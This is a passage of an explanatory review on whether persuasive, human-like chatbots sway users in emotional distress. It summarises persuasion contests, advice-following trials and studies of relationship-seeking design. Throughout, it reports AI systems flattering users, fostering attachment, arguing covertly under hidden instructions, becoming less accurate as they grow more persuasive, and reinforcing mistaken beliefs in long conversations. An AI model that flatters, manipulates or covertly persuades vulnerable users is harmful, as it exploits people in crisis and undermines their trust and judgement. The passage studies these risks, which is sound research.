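# Persuasive and human-like chatbots and users in emotional distress

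## The question and its terms

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Today's chatbots run on large language models, which learn from very large collections of text how to continue a passage plausibly. Most people use chatbots to work, study and look things up, but many also turn to them when they are lonely, grieving, ill or suicidal. Chatbots have also become more persuasive and more human-like. The question is whether these changes give them more influence over people in distress, and whether that influence helps or harms those people.

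### Influence and its forms

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, has run some of the largest experiments in this area, and its terms are a useful starting point. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025) defines influence as any case where an AI system convinces a person to do, believe or feel something they otherwise would not, and divides it into deception, persuasion and relationship-seeking. Deception means deliberately and strategically misinforming the user. Persuasion means directly convincing users to adopt a belief or take an action, and it can be entirely truthful. Relationship-seeking means producing outputs that encourage the user to treat the system as a social partner, for instance by mirroring the user's emotions.

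Deception, persuasion and rapport combine in practice. A system might lie to persuade someone, or it might use rapport and what the user has confided to persuade more effectively. The second combination matters most for a person in distress, who may have confided a great deal.

The word "deliberately" is a problem because definitions of persuasion and deception often rest on intention and belief, and, as *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) notes, neither concept applies straightforwardly to a language model. Experimenters avoid this problem by measuring what happens to people, which they can do without knowing what, if anything, the model intends. The *persuasive effect* of a chatbot is the shift in people's stated agreement after a conversation, in percentage points, compared with a group who had a neutral conversation. To measure attachment, *Neural steering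 vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) relied chiefly on *separation distress*, the sadness a user reports at ending or losing contact with the chatbot.

### Human-likeness and anthropomorphism

*Human-likeness* is a property of the system, while *anthropomorphism* is something the user does, though researchers often use the words interchangeably. Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, reserve the first for features that a designer puts in to imitate people. The second is the psychological process of attributing human properties or mental states to something that is not human. In their example, a robot backs away when a person approaches. One onlooker might decide that the robot is frightened, and another, seeing the same behavior, that it is politely making room.

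Most chatbots have no body, so their human-likeness lies in language and presentation. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) describes a taxonomy of identity cues such as a name or gender, verbal cues such as small talk and self-disclosure, and nonverbal cues such as emoticons or a typing indicator. Kirk and colleagues add humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience. A language model can pick up a warm manner in training without any designer choosing it, so for chatbots it makes more sense to count every feature that suggests a person, whether or not it was intended. The distinction between human-likeness and anthropomorphism still matters in practice. A company can remove a chatbot's invented life story, and a law can require this, but neither can do much about a user's readiness to see a mind in the chatbot.

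That readiness varies from person to person. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026) summarises the standard account, a 2007 theory by Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo. People know a great deal about being human, so they use that knowledge to understand an unfamiliar agent ("elicited agent knowledge"). They want to explain and predict what the agent does, and they can do so easily by giving it human traits ("effectance motivation"). They also need company, and are more likely to seek it from something that is not human when they lack human company ("sociality motivation").

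The need for company links loneliness to chatbots, and experiments support this. According to *Older adults’ social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts*, people who are chronically lonely, or whom experimenters have made to feel lonely, are more likely to attribute human characteristics to pets and devices. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants ascribed more mind to non-human agents after being told they were the type to end up alone, with few close relationships. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) cites similar evidence from research on chatbots, where loneliness is associated with more anthropomorphism, emotional connection and trust.

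*Differential relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies* reports that, among 217 adults, lonelier people anthropomorphised more, as the theory predicts, but so did people with more social ties, at least in their recollections of childhood and on the overall score. Feeling alone is different from having few contacts, and perhaps only the feeling leads people to anthropomorphise more. That still wouldn't explain why people with more ties did so too.

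Researchers also disagree about whether familiarity makes machines seem more or less human-like, which matters a good deal for people who talk to a chatbot every night. Phillips and de Visser suggest that people may attribute fewer human qualities to robots as they come to understand how they work, but *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* cites a finding that more frequent users of text chatbots see them as more human-like.

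### Vulnerability and crisis

*Vulnerability* means a higher chance of coming to harm, and it can be lasting or temporary. Years of isolation or a chronic illness make a person vulnerable for a long time, while a bereavement, a rejection or a suicidal night does so temporarily, though the danger may be greater while it lasts. The loneliness experiments are relevant to both kinds, since a discouraging forecast from an experimenter was enough to change how people saw non-human things.

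A *crisis* is a period of acute distress in which a person's usual ways of coping are not enough. It does not require a diagnosis, and it can affect someone who was well a few months earlier. This makes it hard to protect vulnerable users by identifying them in advance. A service can use age or medical history to identify some of them when they open an account, but it cannot predict later events such as a bereavement.

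### What training rewards

Developers first train a chatbot's language model to predict text. They then use *fine-tuning*, which is further training on chosen examples, to change how the model behaves. In a common form of training on human preferences, people compare two answers to the same message and pick the better one. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the chatbot so that the second model scores its answers higher. The chatbot therefore tends to produce answers that people approve of on a first reading.

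Kirk and colleagues see a mismatch between the brief, isolated exchanges in which raters give their approval and the months that real users may spend talking to the same system. They warn that a model optimised for short-term appeal may learn to exploit people's need for social connection. If raters like a warm answer that takes their side, the procedure rewards warmth and agreement, even when a blunter answer would have left the rater better off a month later. The same pressure can produce *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Researchers have since induced and measured sycophancy in experiments.

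Some evidence fits this account. Kirk and colleagues had a language model score 100 AI models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking, from 1 to 10, and the scores rose by about 0.95 points a year. In their month-long trial, the extra appeal of a relationship-seeking chatbot shrank with use. The rise does not prove that ratings are the cause, because companies may also have chosen to make their products friendlier. It also differs from what people say they want when asked directly. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* mentions a survey of over a thousand people in which most UK respondents agreed that AI should refrain from expressing emotions.

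### How many people use chatbots for support

Before that trial began, Kirk and colleagues surveyed its 2,028 participants, a sample chosen to match the UK's adult population. Over the previous year, 33% had used AI for company, conversation or emotional support; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Among those who reported any such use, 5% had used a *companion chatbot*, a product for friendship, romance or emotional company, while 68% had used a *general-purpose chatbot* such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Rules that cover only companion products would therefore miss most of this activity.

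The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) reports an almost identical figure, 31%, but it covers regular users of language models, not all adults, and includes people who ask for help with decisions. In the same December 2025 survey of 2,000 adults, 38% said they trusted language models for advice on personal relationships.

Such totals don't separate users by how distressed they are. For *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, a study that reached the news in November 2026, Dorit Hadar Shoval and Elad Refoua surveyed 584 Israeli adults who had used a general-purpose AI tool in the previous year. Of these, 29.3% had turned to one for emotional support or coping advice, and the share rose to 47% among those in severe psychological distress.

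Distress was the main predictor of use of AI support. People with an anxious attachment style, a lasting tendency to worry about rejection and abandonment, also turned to it more often, but most of that association disappeared once the researchers took distress into account. People who tend to avoid closeness used it less, even when they were in need.

Hadar Shoval told The Jerusalem Post that the severely distressed group had only 66 people (*Israelis in emotional distress are turning to ChatGPT for help, study finds*), so the 47% represents about 31 people and has a margin of error of roughly 12 points. The participants came from an online panel and do not represent Israelis in general.

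OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The same share shows signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, with some overlap between the groups. Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) applies the estimate for suicidal planning or intent to more than 800 million weekly users, which gives over a million people a week. OpenAI cautions that these conversations are so rare that small changes in method could change the figures considerably, and that it has to accept some false alarms when detecting them.

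### The argument in five steps

The case for examining crisis use in its own right runs as follows.

1. **Chatbots change what people believe and do.** The AI Security Institute found conversational AI persuasive under controlled conditions. Further training and prompting made more difference than the size of the model or tailoring to the individual, and the techniques that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

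2. **Human-likeness builds trust and attachment.** This is a claim about cause, so the best evidence for it comes from a *randomised controlled trial*, an experiment that assigns people to conditions by chance, so that differences in outcome can be put down to the condition. Here the condition is the chatbot's manner.

3. **People in distress are more drawn to such chatbots, or more affected by them.** The Israeli survey supports the first half. So does a survey of 5,663 adults in six European countries, which Futurism describes: users of social chatbots reported poorer mental well-being in every country, possibly because people turn to chatbots when things are already going badly. Neither survey can establish that the same words move a distressed person further than a calm one.

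4. **Answers get worse when users show distress.** A chatbot might endorse a hopeless belief, for example, or miss an indirect sign of suicidal thinking. The relevant comparison is with the answers that the same chatbot gives to a user who seems well.

5. **In a crisis, little else corrects an error.** NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) concerns a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot and kept them from her therapist, her parents and her best friend. Her isolation may be unusual. Dolan (2026), in *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support*, reports on a survey of more than 24,000 secondary school students in England, of whom only 2.7% used chatbots for mental health support. Nearly all of those also had help from friends, family or services, although around two-thirds still wanted more.

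The argument could keep some of its force even if one of its steps were wrong. If human-likeness added nothing, a persuasive chatbot that answered suicidal users badly would still be dangerous. But if the answers were reliably good, extra influence over people in distress could be welcome, for example when a chatbot persuades someone to phone a friend.

### Rival views

Defenders of chatbots say that they help people who have no one else, and that the fair comparison is often with no help at all. The interviewees in PsyPost's *Generative AI chatbots like ChatGPT can act as an emotional sanctuary* described support through their darkest times, and some called it life changing. Such interviews show that chatbots can help, but not how often they do. Evidence of benefit also comes from a trial with 995 Israeli students, published in *JAMA Network Open* in April 2026 and covered in PsyPost's *Conversational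 AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*. But the students' situation differed from that of a person alone with a general-purpose chatbot. They had mild to moderate distress, and according to the news release on EurekAlert!, the platform alerted a human support team, available at all hours, when it detected acute risk.

The small average effects that sceptics cite are reassuring about ordinary users but are weak evidence about users in crisis. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a relationship-seeking manner raised users' reliance on the chatbot by less than three percentage points. If OpenAI's rate held among 2,000 trial participants, about three would show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. Even a severe effect on those three would barely change the average.

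Another view accepts that chatbots do harm but blames their agreement with users rather than their human-likeness. Ynetnews' *Is AI making your crisis worse?* describes an analysis of 810 conversations with nine models, in which problematic behaviour could intensify as the conversation went on. A reply that seemed compassionate by itself could be part of a sequence that gradually reinforced a mistaken belief. If agreement is the problem, a cold chatbot that agreed with a deluded user might do as much damage as a warm one, and a warm chatbot that disagreed might do some good. Developers could then train the model to contradict people when it should, whereas if human-likeness is the problem, they could remove the simulated feelings. Training on approval can reward warmth and agreement together, so their effects are hard to separate in ordinary chatbots. Experiments that change one and hold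 the other constant provide better evidence.

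## Contests between AI and human persuaders

The argument for examining crisis use starts from the claim that chatbots change what people believe and do. Comparing chatbots with skilled human persuaders helps show how strong that influence is. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion.

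### How the contests worked

Three of the experiments were about opinions. Each participant first rated a statement about UK policy, for example that the country should raise the state pension age, by answering three questions on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then paired the participant at random with a human or an AI persuader, without revealing which. The two exchanged two to ten rounds of typed messages, usually over about 15 minutes, and the participant answered the three questions again.

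People rarely give exactly the same answers twice, so the researchers needed a control group to measure how far ratings drift without persuasion. This group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic. If people who began at 50 finished, on average, at 51 after the neutral chat and at 64 after a persuasive one, the persuasive effect would be 13 points. That average could come from many small shifts or a few large ones.

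The researchers tried hard to find people who could persuade better than the AI. They began with 132 members of the public, then held a four-round tournament among 1,154 others and kept the best 87. They also recruited 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the ten policy statements and spent about eight paid hours researching them. They hired 19 professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had typically held around 10,000 canvassing conversations. The best performers in each expert group could win up to £1,000. The researchers used AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and instructed them to persuade by providing information.

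| Human persuaders | Their persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's own effect was about 13 points. Among participants who initially opposed the statement, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group. Even the best human persuader seems to have had less effect than AI. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each of 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments, and the largest, for a coached debater, was 9.9 points.

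In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after the conversation. The AI competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity between 2016 and 2023. In the current version of the paper, from November 2026, the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person over the control group, and the canvassers increased them by 6.6 pence. The figures in an earlier version were 17.2 and 6.4 pence. A pound just received from a researcher is easy to give away, so the result is little evidence about larger sacrifices, but it shows that AI can influence actions as well as opinions.

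Most of the influence wore off. The team contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the first two experiments and five months after the third. By then, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effects had also shrunk. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1, and the earlier conversation no longer detectably affected how much they gave.

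### Why AI won

In the first experiment, the AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap by coaching the humans and slowing down the AI.

Forty-three of the debaters returned for coaching, which consisted of two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see how much each of their old conversations had persuaded the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be due to chance.

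Slowing down the AI made a much bigger difference. The researchers held a second group of AI persuaders to roughly the debaters' original pace, about 51 words per message and 92 seconds per reply. The estimated difference in persuasiveness between the restricted AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of about 1.7 either way. Without the restriction, AI was 4.2 points more persuasive. Participants stayed for about the same number of rounds with both versions, so early departures do not explain the restricted AI's weaker result.

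Participants rated the restricted AI 7.5 points more human-like than the unrestricted AI, although it persuaded them less. Their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned from it were each almost 12 points lower. If AI had been beating the experts by seeming human, the restriction should have increased its lead.

The volume of information is the better explanation. The restriction cut checkable claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. Across the human and AI groups, those that made more claims were also more persuasive. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers no longer found a clear difference between AI and human persuaders.

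The number of claims probably doesn't fully explain the result, however. The coached debaters' 54% increase was only 1.6 extra claims, which implies they made four or five per conversation. The restricted AI made more than twice as many and still only tied with them, so the debaters apparently persuaded more per claim. The restriction also changed length, speed and information at the same time. Participants felt less understood by the restricted AI and enjoyed its company less, though these ratings fell only about half as far as their ratings of its information.

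Human-likeness may still add to a chatbot's influence. The experiment explains AI's lead over human experts, but the researchers did not deliberately vary how human-like the chatbots were. Information is also a less secure explanation for donations, because participants in that experiment rated the AI above the canvassers on empathy and on stirring their emotions, as well as on the information it gave.

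### What makes a model more persuasive

The instruction to provide information came from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, an earlier study published in *Science*. In it, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 UK adults and 707 political issues. A chat with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

The size of a model mattered less than *post-training*, which covers fine-tuning and related methods. The team estimated that ten times as much computing power in the initial training would add 1.6 points to a model's persuasive effect. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o of about the same size but with different post-training differed by 3.5 points.

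The researchers also used post-training to make models more persuasive. They trained a second model to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the largest predicted shift. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, enough to match a version of GPT-4o. The procedure resembles training on human approval, but it optimizes for opinion change instead.

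Prompting also mattered, as models told to use facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, 27% more than those told only to be as persuasive as possible. Deep canvassing, a technique in which the persuader listens without judging and draws out the other person's experiences, worked less well than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual added only 0.4 points on average, but the personal details used were mostly the participant's opinion on the issue, their reasons, and facts such as age and politics. A person who has confided in a chatbot for weeks may have told it about a dead parent or a failing marriage, and this study cannot show how much those details would help a persuader.

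The gains came with a loss of accuracy. When the newer version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would have an effect of 15.9 points, with about 30% of claims inaccurate, compared with an average of 16% across all conditions.

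Chatbots do not seem to persuade people through falsehoods. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the AI Security Institute, suggests that models may run out of reliable facts and start using weaker ones. This is somewhat reassuring for developers, since a truthful chatbot need not be a weak persuader, but someone reading a long, fluent reply still has no easy way to tell which claims are wrong.

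### Covert argument in everyday use

Participants in all these experiments were paid to sit through an argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, examined what happens when a chatbot argues a case during everyday use. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT, recruited registered voters in three US states and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 of the voters into groups.

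For the next eight weeks, one group used a version with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others used the ordinary version, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion on a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from no effect, although a broader three-question measure showed a small shift. The single open conversation moved opinion by 21 points. These figures are changes in the share of people taking the chatbot's side, so they are not directly comparable with the 0–100 ratings in the contests. On the study's five-point scale, the open conversation moved people by about half a point, or 12% of the scale's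 length, which is close to AI's 13 points in the contests.

The covert effect was tiny partly because the chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more opportunities. But even people who received the covert arguments moved only about a fifth as far as those who had the open conversation, and people whose habits gave the chatbot more opportunities were no more persuaded than the rest. The covert mentions were typically 54 words long, compared with 212 words about basic income in the open conversation.

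Users in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it, though their trust in it did not fall. A company that wanted a stronger effect would have to argue more openly or more often, which Velez and colleagues expect would make the attempt easier to detect.

In a smaller test before the eight weeks began, the researchers paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which described it more favourably to some users than to others. This moved opinion almost half as far as the open argument about basic income had, and part of the effect remained three weeks later. The comparison is rough because the topics differ, but it suggests that a slanted chatbot has considerably more influence when the user is already talking about the subject.

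### A chatbot without hope

Both tone and information can affect people. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of tone in a donation experiment. They had 360 people in the EU and UK chat for three minutes with one of eight versions of a chatbot raising money for a fictional wildlife charity. The versions combined an optimistic or pessimistic attitude, an authoritative or submissive manner, and emotional or rational appeals. The pessimistic ones were told never to mention hope and to focus on loss and death. Participants then decided how much of an imaginary €10 to give.

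The pessimistic versions left people in a worse mood and feeling less in control. People also trusted these versions less and thought them less competent, but donated slightly more. This difference was borderline significant (p = .05), and attitude accounted for about 1% of the variation in donations. Donations did not differ significantly across all eight versions.

Genç and colleagues suggest that people gave to relieve the bad feelings the chatbot had caused, a motive psychologists call negative-state relief. They did not test this explanation, and it is doubtful because, across their whole sample, people in a better mood gave more, about 52 cents for each extra point on the mood scale.

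The effect on mood is much better established, and it matters more for someone in distress. If three minutes with a chatbot that sounds hopeless can lower the mood of people talking about wildlife, a similar tone could harm someone who is already low, even if it changes no belief or decision. The experiment had no distressed group, so it cannot show whether such a person would be affected more than others or would end the chat.

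### What carries over to people in distress

Both large studies by Hackenburg and colleagues had paid volunteers discuss public policy, and neither was about people in crisis. One of the ten statements in the contests was that the UK should legalise physician-assisted suicide, but that concerns the law, not whether the participant wants to live.

The researchers in the 2026 study divided participants by each of 14 demographic, political and psychological characteristics, and AI had a statistically significant lead over human persuaders in 45 of the 49 resulting groups. The main text leaves the psychological characteristics to an appendix and does not mention distress or loneliness among them. Of the 14 characteristics, only the participant's initial opinion and knowledge of the issue made a clear difference to AI's lead, which was larger among people who knew less.

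These comparisons measure AI's lead over humans, not its total effect, so they don't rule out that vulnerable people are easier for AI to persuade. If lonely people were easier for both humans and AI to persuade, AI could have a much larger effect on them while its lead stayed the same.

The small covert effect that Velez and colleagues found is not very reassuring either, because their chatbot had to wait for a subject that users seldom raised. Someone who writes to a chatbot about their own despair has already raised the subject and may stay on it for hours. But the chatbots in all these persuasion experiments were instructed to argue for something. An ordinary chatbot has no such instruction when a user confides in it, and its influence depends on what it happens to encourage or question. Experiments on personal advice come closer to that situation.

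The information explanation may also apply differently to users in distress. A chatbot can produce dozens of facts about pensions, but its information about whether a user's friends would miss them comes almost entirely from the user, who may be describing their life at its worst. Information could still help, for instance by correcting a false belief that no treatment exists or explaining what happens when someone calls a helpline. It is unclear whether a person in acute distress would take in a 300-word reply or be better served by a short one.

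Opinions faded over several months, which is reassuring for elections but less so for a crisis, when a person may act on a belief the same night. The contests also lasted ten rounds at most, making them much shorter than the exchanges in which some users have developed delusions.

Finally, the humans who lost to AI were strangers to the people they tried to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI may not be more persuasive than someone the listener already knows and trusts, such as a friend or doctor. But a friend or doctor can only help if they know something is wrong, and the young woman in NPR's account had told only ChatGPT.

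## A trial of AI advice on health, work and relationships

People who ask a chatbot how to sleep better or whether to leave a job want guidance and have chosen the subject themselves, unlike the participants in the persuasion experiments. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested how often people follow such advice and whether it helps them. Most of the team worked at the AI Security Institute.

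### How the trial worked

In July 2025 the researchers recruited 2,302 adults who broadly matched the UK population. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships and answered 16 questions about that part of their life. Topics included low mood, bullying at work and the recent death of someone close. Software then assigned participants at random to one of nine groups for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o.

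Eight of the groups discussed a personal problem, and the researchers gave the model different hidden instructions for each group. The instructions combined three either-or choices. The researchers gave the model either a brief instruction to keep the user safe or a long list of rules, such as checking whether a suggestion might be dangerous for this particular person. They told it to help either as a good friend would, with any kind of advice, or as a skilled counsellor, therapist or physician would, with specific steps to take. They also either included or left out the participant's demographic details and questionnaire answers.

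The ninth group, the control, talked about a hobby or interest, to account for the general effect of a pleasant chat with a machine. GPT-4o gave advice in these conversations too, about 0.4 pieces per exchange. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of all participants returned to say whether they had followed the advice and to repeat well-being questionnaires.

### Who followed the advice

Of the people who discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. The 16-point gap is more trustworthy than either figure alone, because participants in both groups may have misremembered or exaggerated to please the researchers.

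We can't tell from the trial what people would have done without a chatbot. Someone who already planned to exercise more could truthfully report following advice to do so. Existing plans are unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because people were more likely to follow advice that surprised them.

The team has since expanded the trial to more people and two more models. A Japanese summary of the August 2026 version, ぱふぅ家のホームページ's *AIに人生相談した結果？* (2026), gives similar results.

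| | November 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,302 | 6,474 |
| Models | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 3 Pro |
| Followed advice on a personal problem | 75.6% | 75–79%, depending on the group |
| Followed advice from a chat about hobbies | 59.5% | 55.4% |
| Followed advice on a very severe problem | 62% | 64% |
| Potentially harmful replies, before filtering | 0.09% | 0.33% |
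| Participants who would have seen one | 0.96% | 1.13% |

Of the three choices in the instructions, only personal information clearly affected whether people followed the advice. In the 2025 version, it raised the share who did from 73.6% to 77.7%. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that this information helped the model fit its advice to the person's situation. They expect a larger effect from a commercial chatbot with a memory of tens or hundreds of conversations.

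The friend and counsellor versions of the chatbot had about the same success. The role a chatbot plays may therefore matter little, although the two versions also differed in how specific their advice was. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), a study of an exercise-coaching chatbot, found that people's intention to follow the chatbot's suggestions changed slightly more favourably over time with an empathetic version than with an unempathetic one, by about 0.01 points a day on a five-point scale. Average intention was no higher with the empathetic version.

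The most relevant result for people in distress is that how often participants followed the advice varied with the severity of their problem. The researchers assessed severity by combining participants' own ratings with those of a language model that read the conversations. People with problems of intermediate severity followed the advice most often. Those who rated their problem as very severe followed it least often, but 62% still did. That is barely more than the control group's rate for advice about hobbies, so personal advice may have had little extra influence on people with the worst problems.

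There are several possible reasons. People with severe problems may trust a chatbot less, or have less energy to act. They may also have received advice that takes longer than three weeks to carry out, such as seeing a specialist. The researchers did not assign people to severe or mild problems, so they could not separate these explanations.

The stakes of the advice were only weakly related to the severity of the problem. A language model rated the stakes by how consequential the main piece of advice was, how hard it would be to undo and how long it would take. In the 2025 version, people followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice, more than 60% of the time, though the estimated rate fell somewhat as the stakes rose. In the expanded trial, people were slightly less likely to follow advice as the stakes rose, but the rate stayed above 65%.

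Luettgau and colleagues see a safety problem because users don't seem to become much more cautious when a mistake would do them more harm. Their concern is reasonable, but people aren't necessarily wrong to follow advice about as often when the stakes are higher, since they also have more to gain if it is good. The danger is that they may not be able to tell when it is bad.

The researchers found no clear link between a chatbot's overall sycophancy score and whether people followed its advice. After seeing the results, they split the score into five parts and found that two of them, flattery and seeking the user's approval, were linked to following advice. These are only correlations. The chatbot may have praised motivated users for announcing plans they would have carried out anyway.

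Religious people, younger people and experienced chatbot users were more likely to follow the advice. The finding about experienced users may be a concern if experience makes people less critical, but people who find chatbots useful are also more likely to keep using them.

### Evidence beyond self-reports

People may also be poor judges of how much they rely on chatbots. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) analysed 140,000 prompts from chat histories donated by 52 people. Many were unaware of how they used chatbots to settle subjective personal questions, and some were unhappy about it once they saw the analysis. Self-reports can therefore understate a chatbot's influence as well as exaggerate it.

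*Directional AI Advice* (2026) used a firmer measure, medical records, in a field experiment that gave randomly chosen patients access to a health chatbot. Their doctors prescribed less and ordered more diagnostic tests, mainly when the doctors described themselves as open to patients' input. Over the following months, testing stayed 1.6 percentage points higher, but the drop in prescribing faded.

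Patients with access to the chatbot were also less satisfied, found communication with their doctors less smooth and said they were less likely to follow medical advice. So a chatbot can affect a professional's influence. Reducing that influence could protect a patient from a careless doctor, but it could also leave the patient less willing to listen to one of the few people able to correct the chatbot.

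### Well-being

The advice did not make people measurably happier than talking about a hobby. The researchers combined questionnaires on mood, depression, anxiety, sleep, work and social life into a single well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than those who had discussed a hobby. By the follow-up, the difference had disappeared.

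According to the summary of the expanded trial, well-being rose at first in both groups and then returned to its earlier level. Talking about a hobby raised it more, so the other group's lower score does not necessarily mean that the conversations upset people. Talking to a person about a painful subject for twenty minutes might have the same result, but the trial did not test this.

People who followed the advice reported greater improvements in well-being than those who ignored it, but this was equally true of people who followed advice about their hobbies. Acting on almost any suggestion may be good for people, or people already ready to make changes may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Personal information brought a small benefit at the follow-up, but the advice groups still did no better than the control group.

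Users' satisfaction is a weak guide to benefit. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful. It may well help in ways that a well-being score doesn't measure, such as making sense of a lab result. In the trial, though, people who followed advice about a hobby were just as likely to say it had made them feel better as people who followed advice about a personal problem.

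The team also used two short screening questionnaires, for depression and anxiety, to look for individuals who got worse. They counted people who moved into the range that suggests a clinical problem, and people whose score worsened by at least two points. About 6–8% of participants in each group got worse by these measures, with no clear difference between the groups.

Some people's symptoms will worsen over any three weeks, so the control group is needed for comparison. But it had only about 240 members at the follow-up. This gives a margin of error of roughly 3.5 percentage points when comparing it with the other eight groups, so the trial could have missed a rise from 7% to 10%. It could certainly have missed a severe effect on one person in several hundred.

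### Harmful replies

A smaller language model checked each of GPT-4o's replies for harmful advice before participants saw it. If a reply was flagged, the software discarded it and generated another. After the trial, the researchers reviewed the discarded replies by hand and judged that 0.09% of everything GPT-4o had written was potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants, or about one in a hundred, would have seen at least one such reply.

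In the expanded trial, the share of replies that were harmful more than tripled, but the share of participants who would have seen one barely rose. Unless the team changed how it counted them, the harmful replies must have clustered in a few conversations. The long list of safety rules made no detectable difference in the 2025 version, though with so few harmful replies, a difference would have been hard to detect.

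The filter was least certain about mental health advice, where a distressed person would need it most. The team trained it on examples of advice that professionals had graded from harmless to severely harmful. The graders' agreement was 0.35 for medical advice and only 0.11 for mental health, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers then dropped the least consistent graders and the most disputed examples. The filter was 96% accurate in a test that also left out the middle grade of harm, so that figure is weak evidence of how it handles borderline cases.

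The trial also did not test whether technical advice was correct. In 2026, the University of Oxford announced the results of a large user study in which people used language models to make medical decisions. The university warned that the models can give inaccurate, inconsistent and potentially dangerous advice to people asking about their own symptoms.

### From everyday problems to a crisis

Luettgau and colleagues avoided studying chatbot use in a crisis, for ethical and safety reasons. They used a general sample instead of a clinical one, told participants to treat the advice with caution and gave them details of mental health support. Someone using a chatbot alone may have none of these protections. The low rate of harm is therefore evidence about supervised conversations on everyday problems, and the researchers warn against extending it to vulnerable users.

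The results on following advice apply somewhat better to users in distress. They are strong evidence that people don't treat a chatbot's advice as mere entertainment, even when their problem is serious. But they don't show that a crisis makes people more likely to follow advice. People followed it less often for very severe problems, which, if anything, suggests the opposite.

Even so, following advice less often would not necessarily protect someone in crisis. Much good advice takes effort, such as making an appointment or going for a walk, and a severely depressed person may not manage it. Bad advice can be easier to follow, as when a chatbot encourages someone to keep their despair to themselves, which requires no action. The trial counted only whether people followed advice, so it could not detect such a difference.

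### Five days of relationship advice

A single conversation also can't show what happens when people keep coming back. In a Google DeepMind trial reported in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people completed five daily conversations of 15 to 20 minutes about their relationships. The conversations had set topics, such as personal boundaries, an old hurt or a difficult conversation they needed to have.

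The researchers randomly divided participants into three groups. In the first group, the chatbot started afresh each day. In the second, it received summaries of the earlier conversations, and in the third, it had a profile based on a long questionnaire the participant filled in beforehand.

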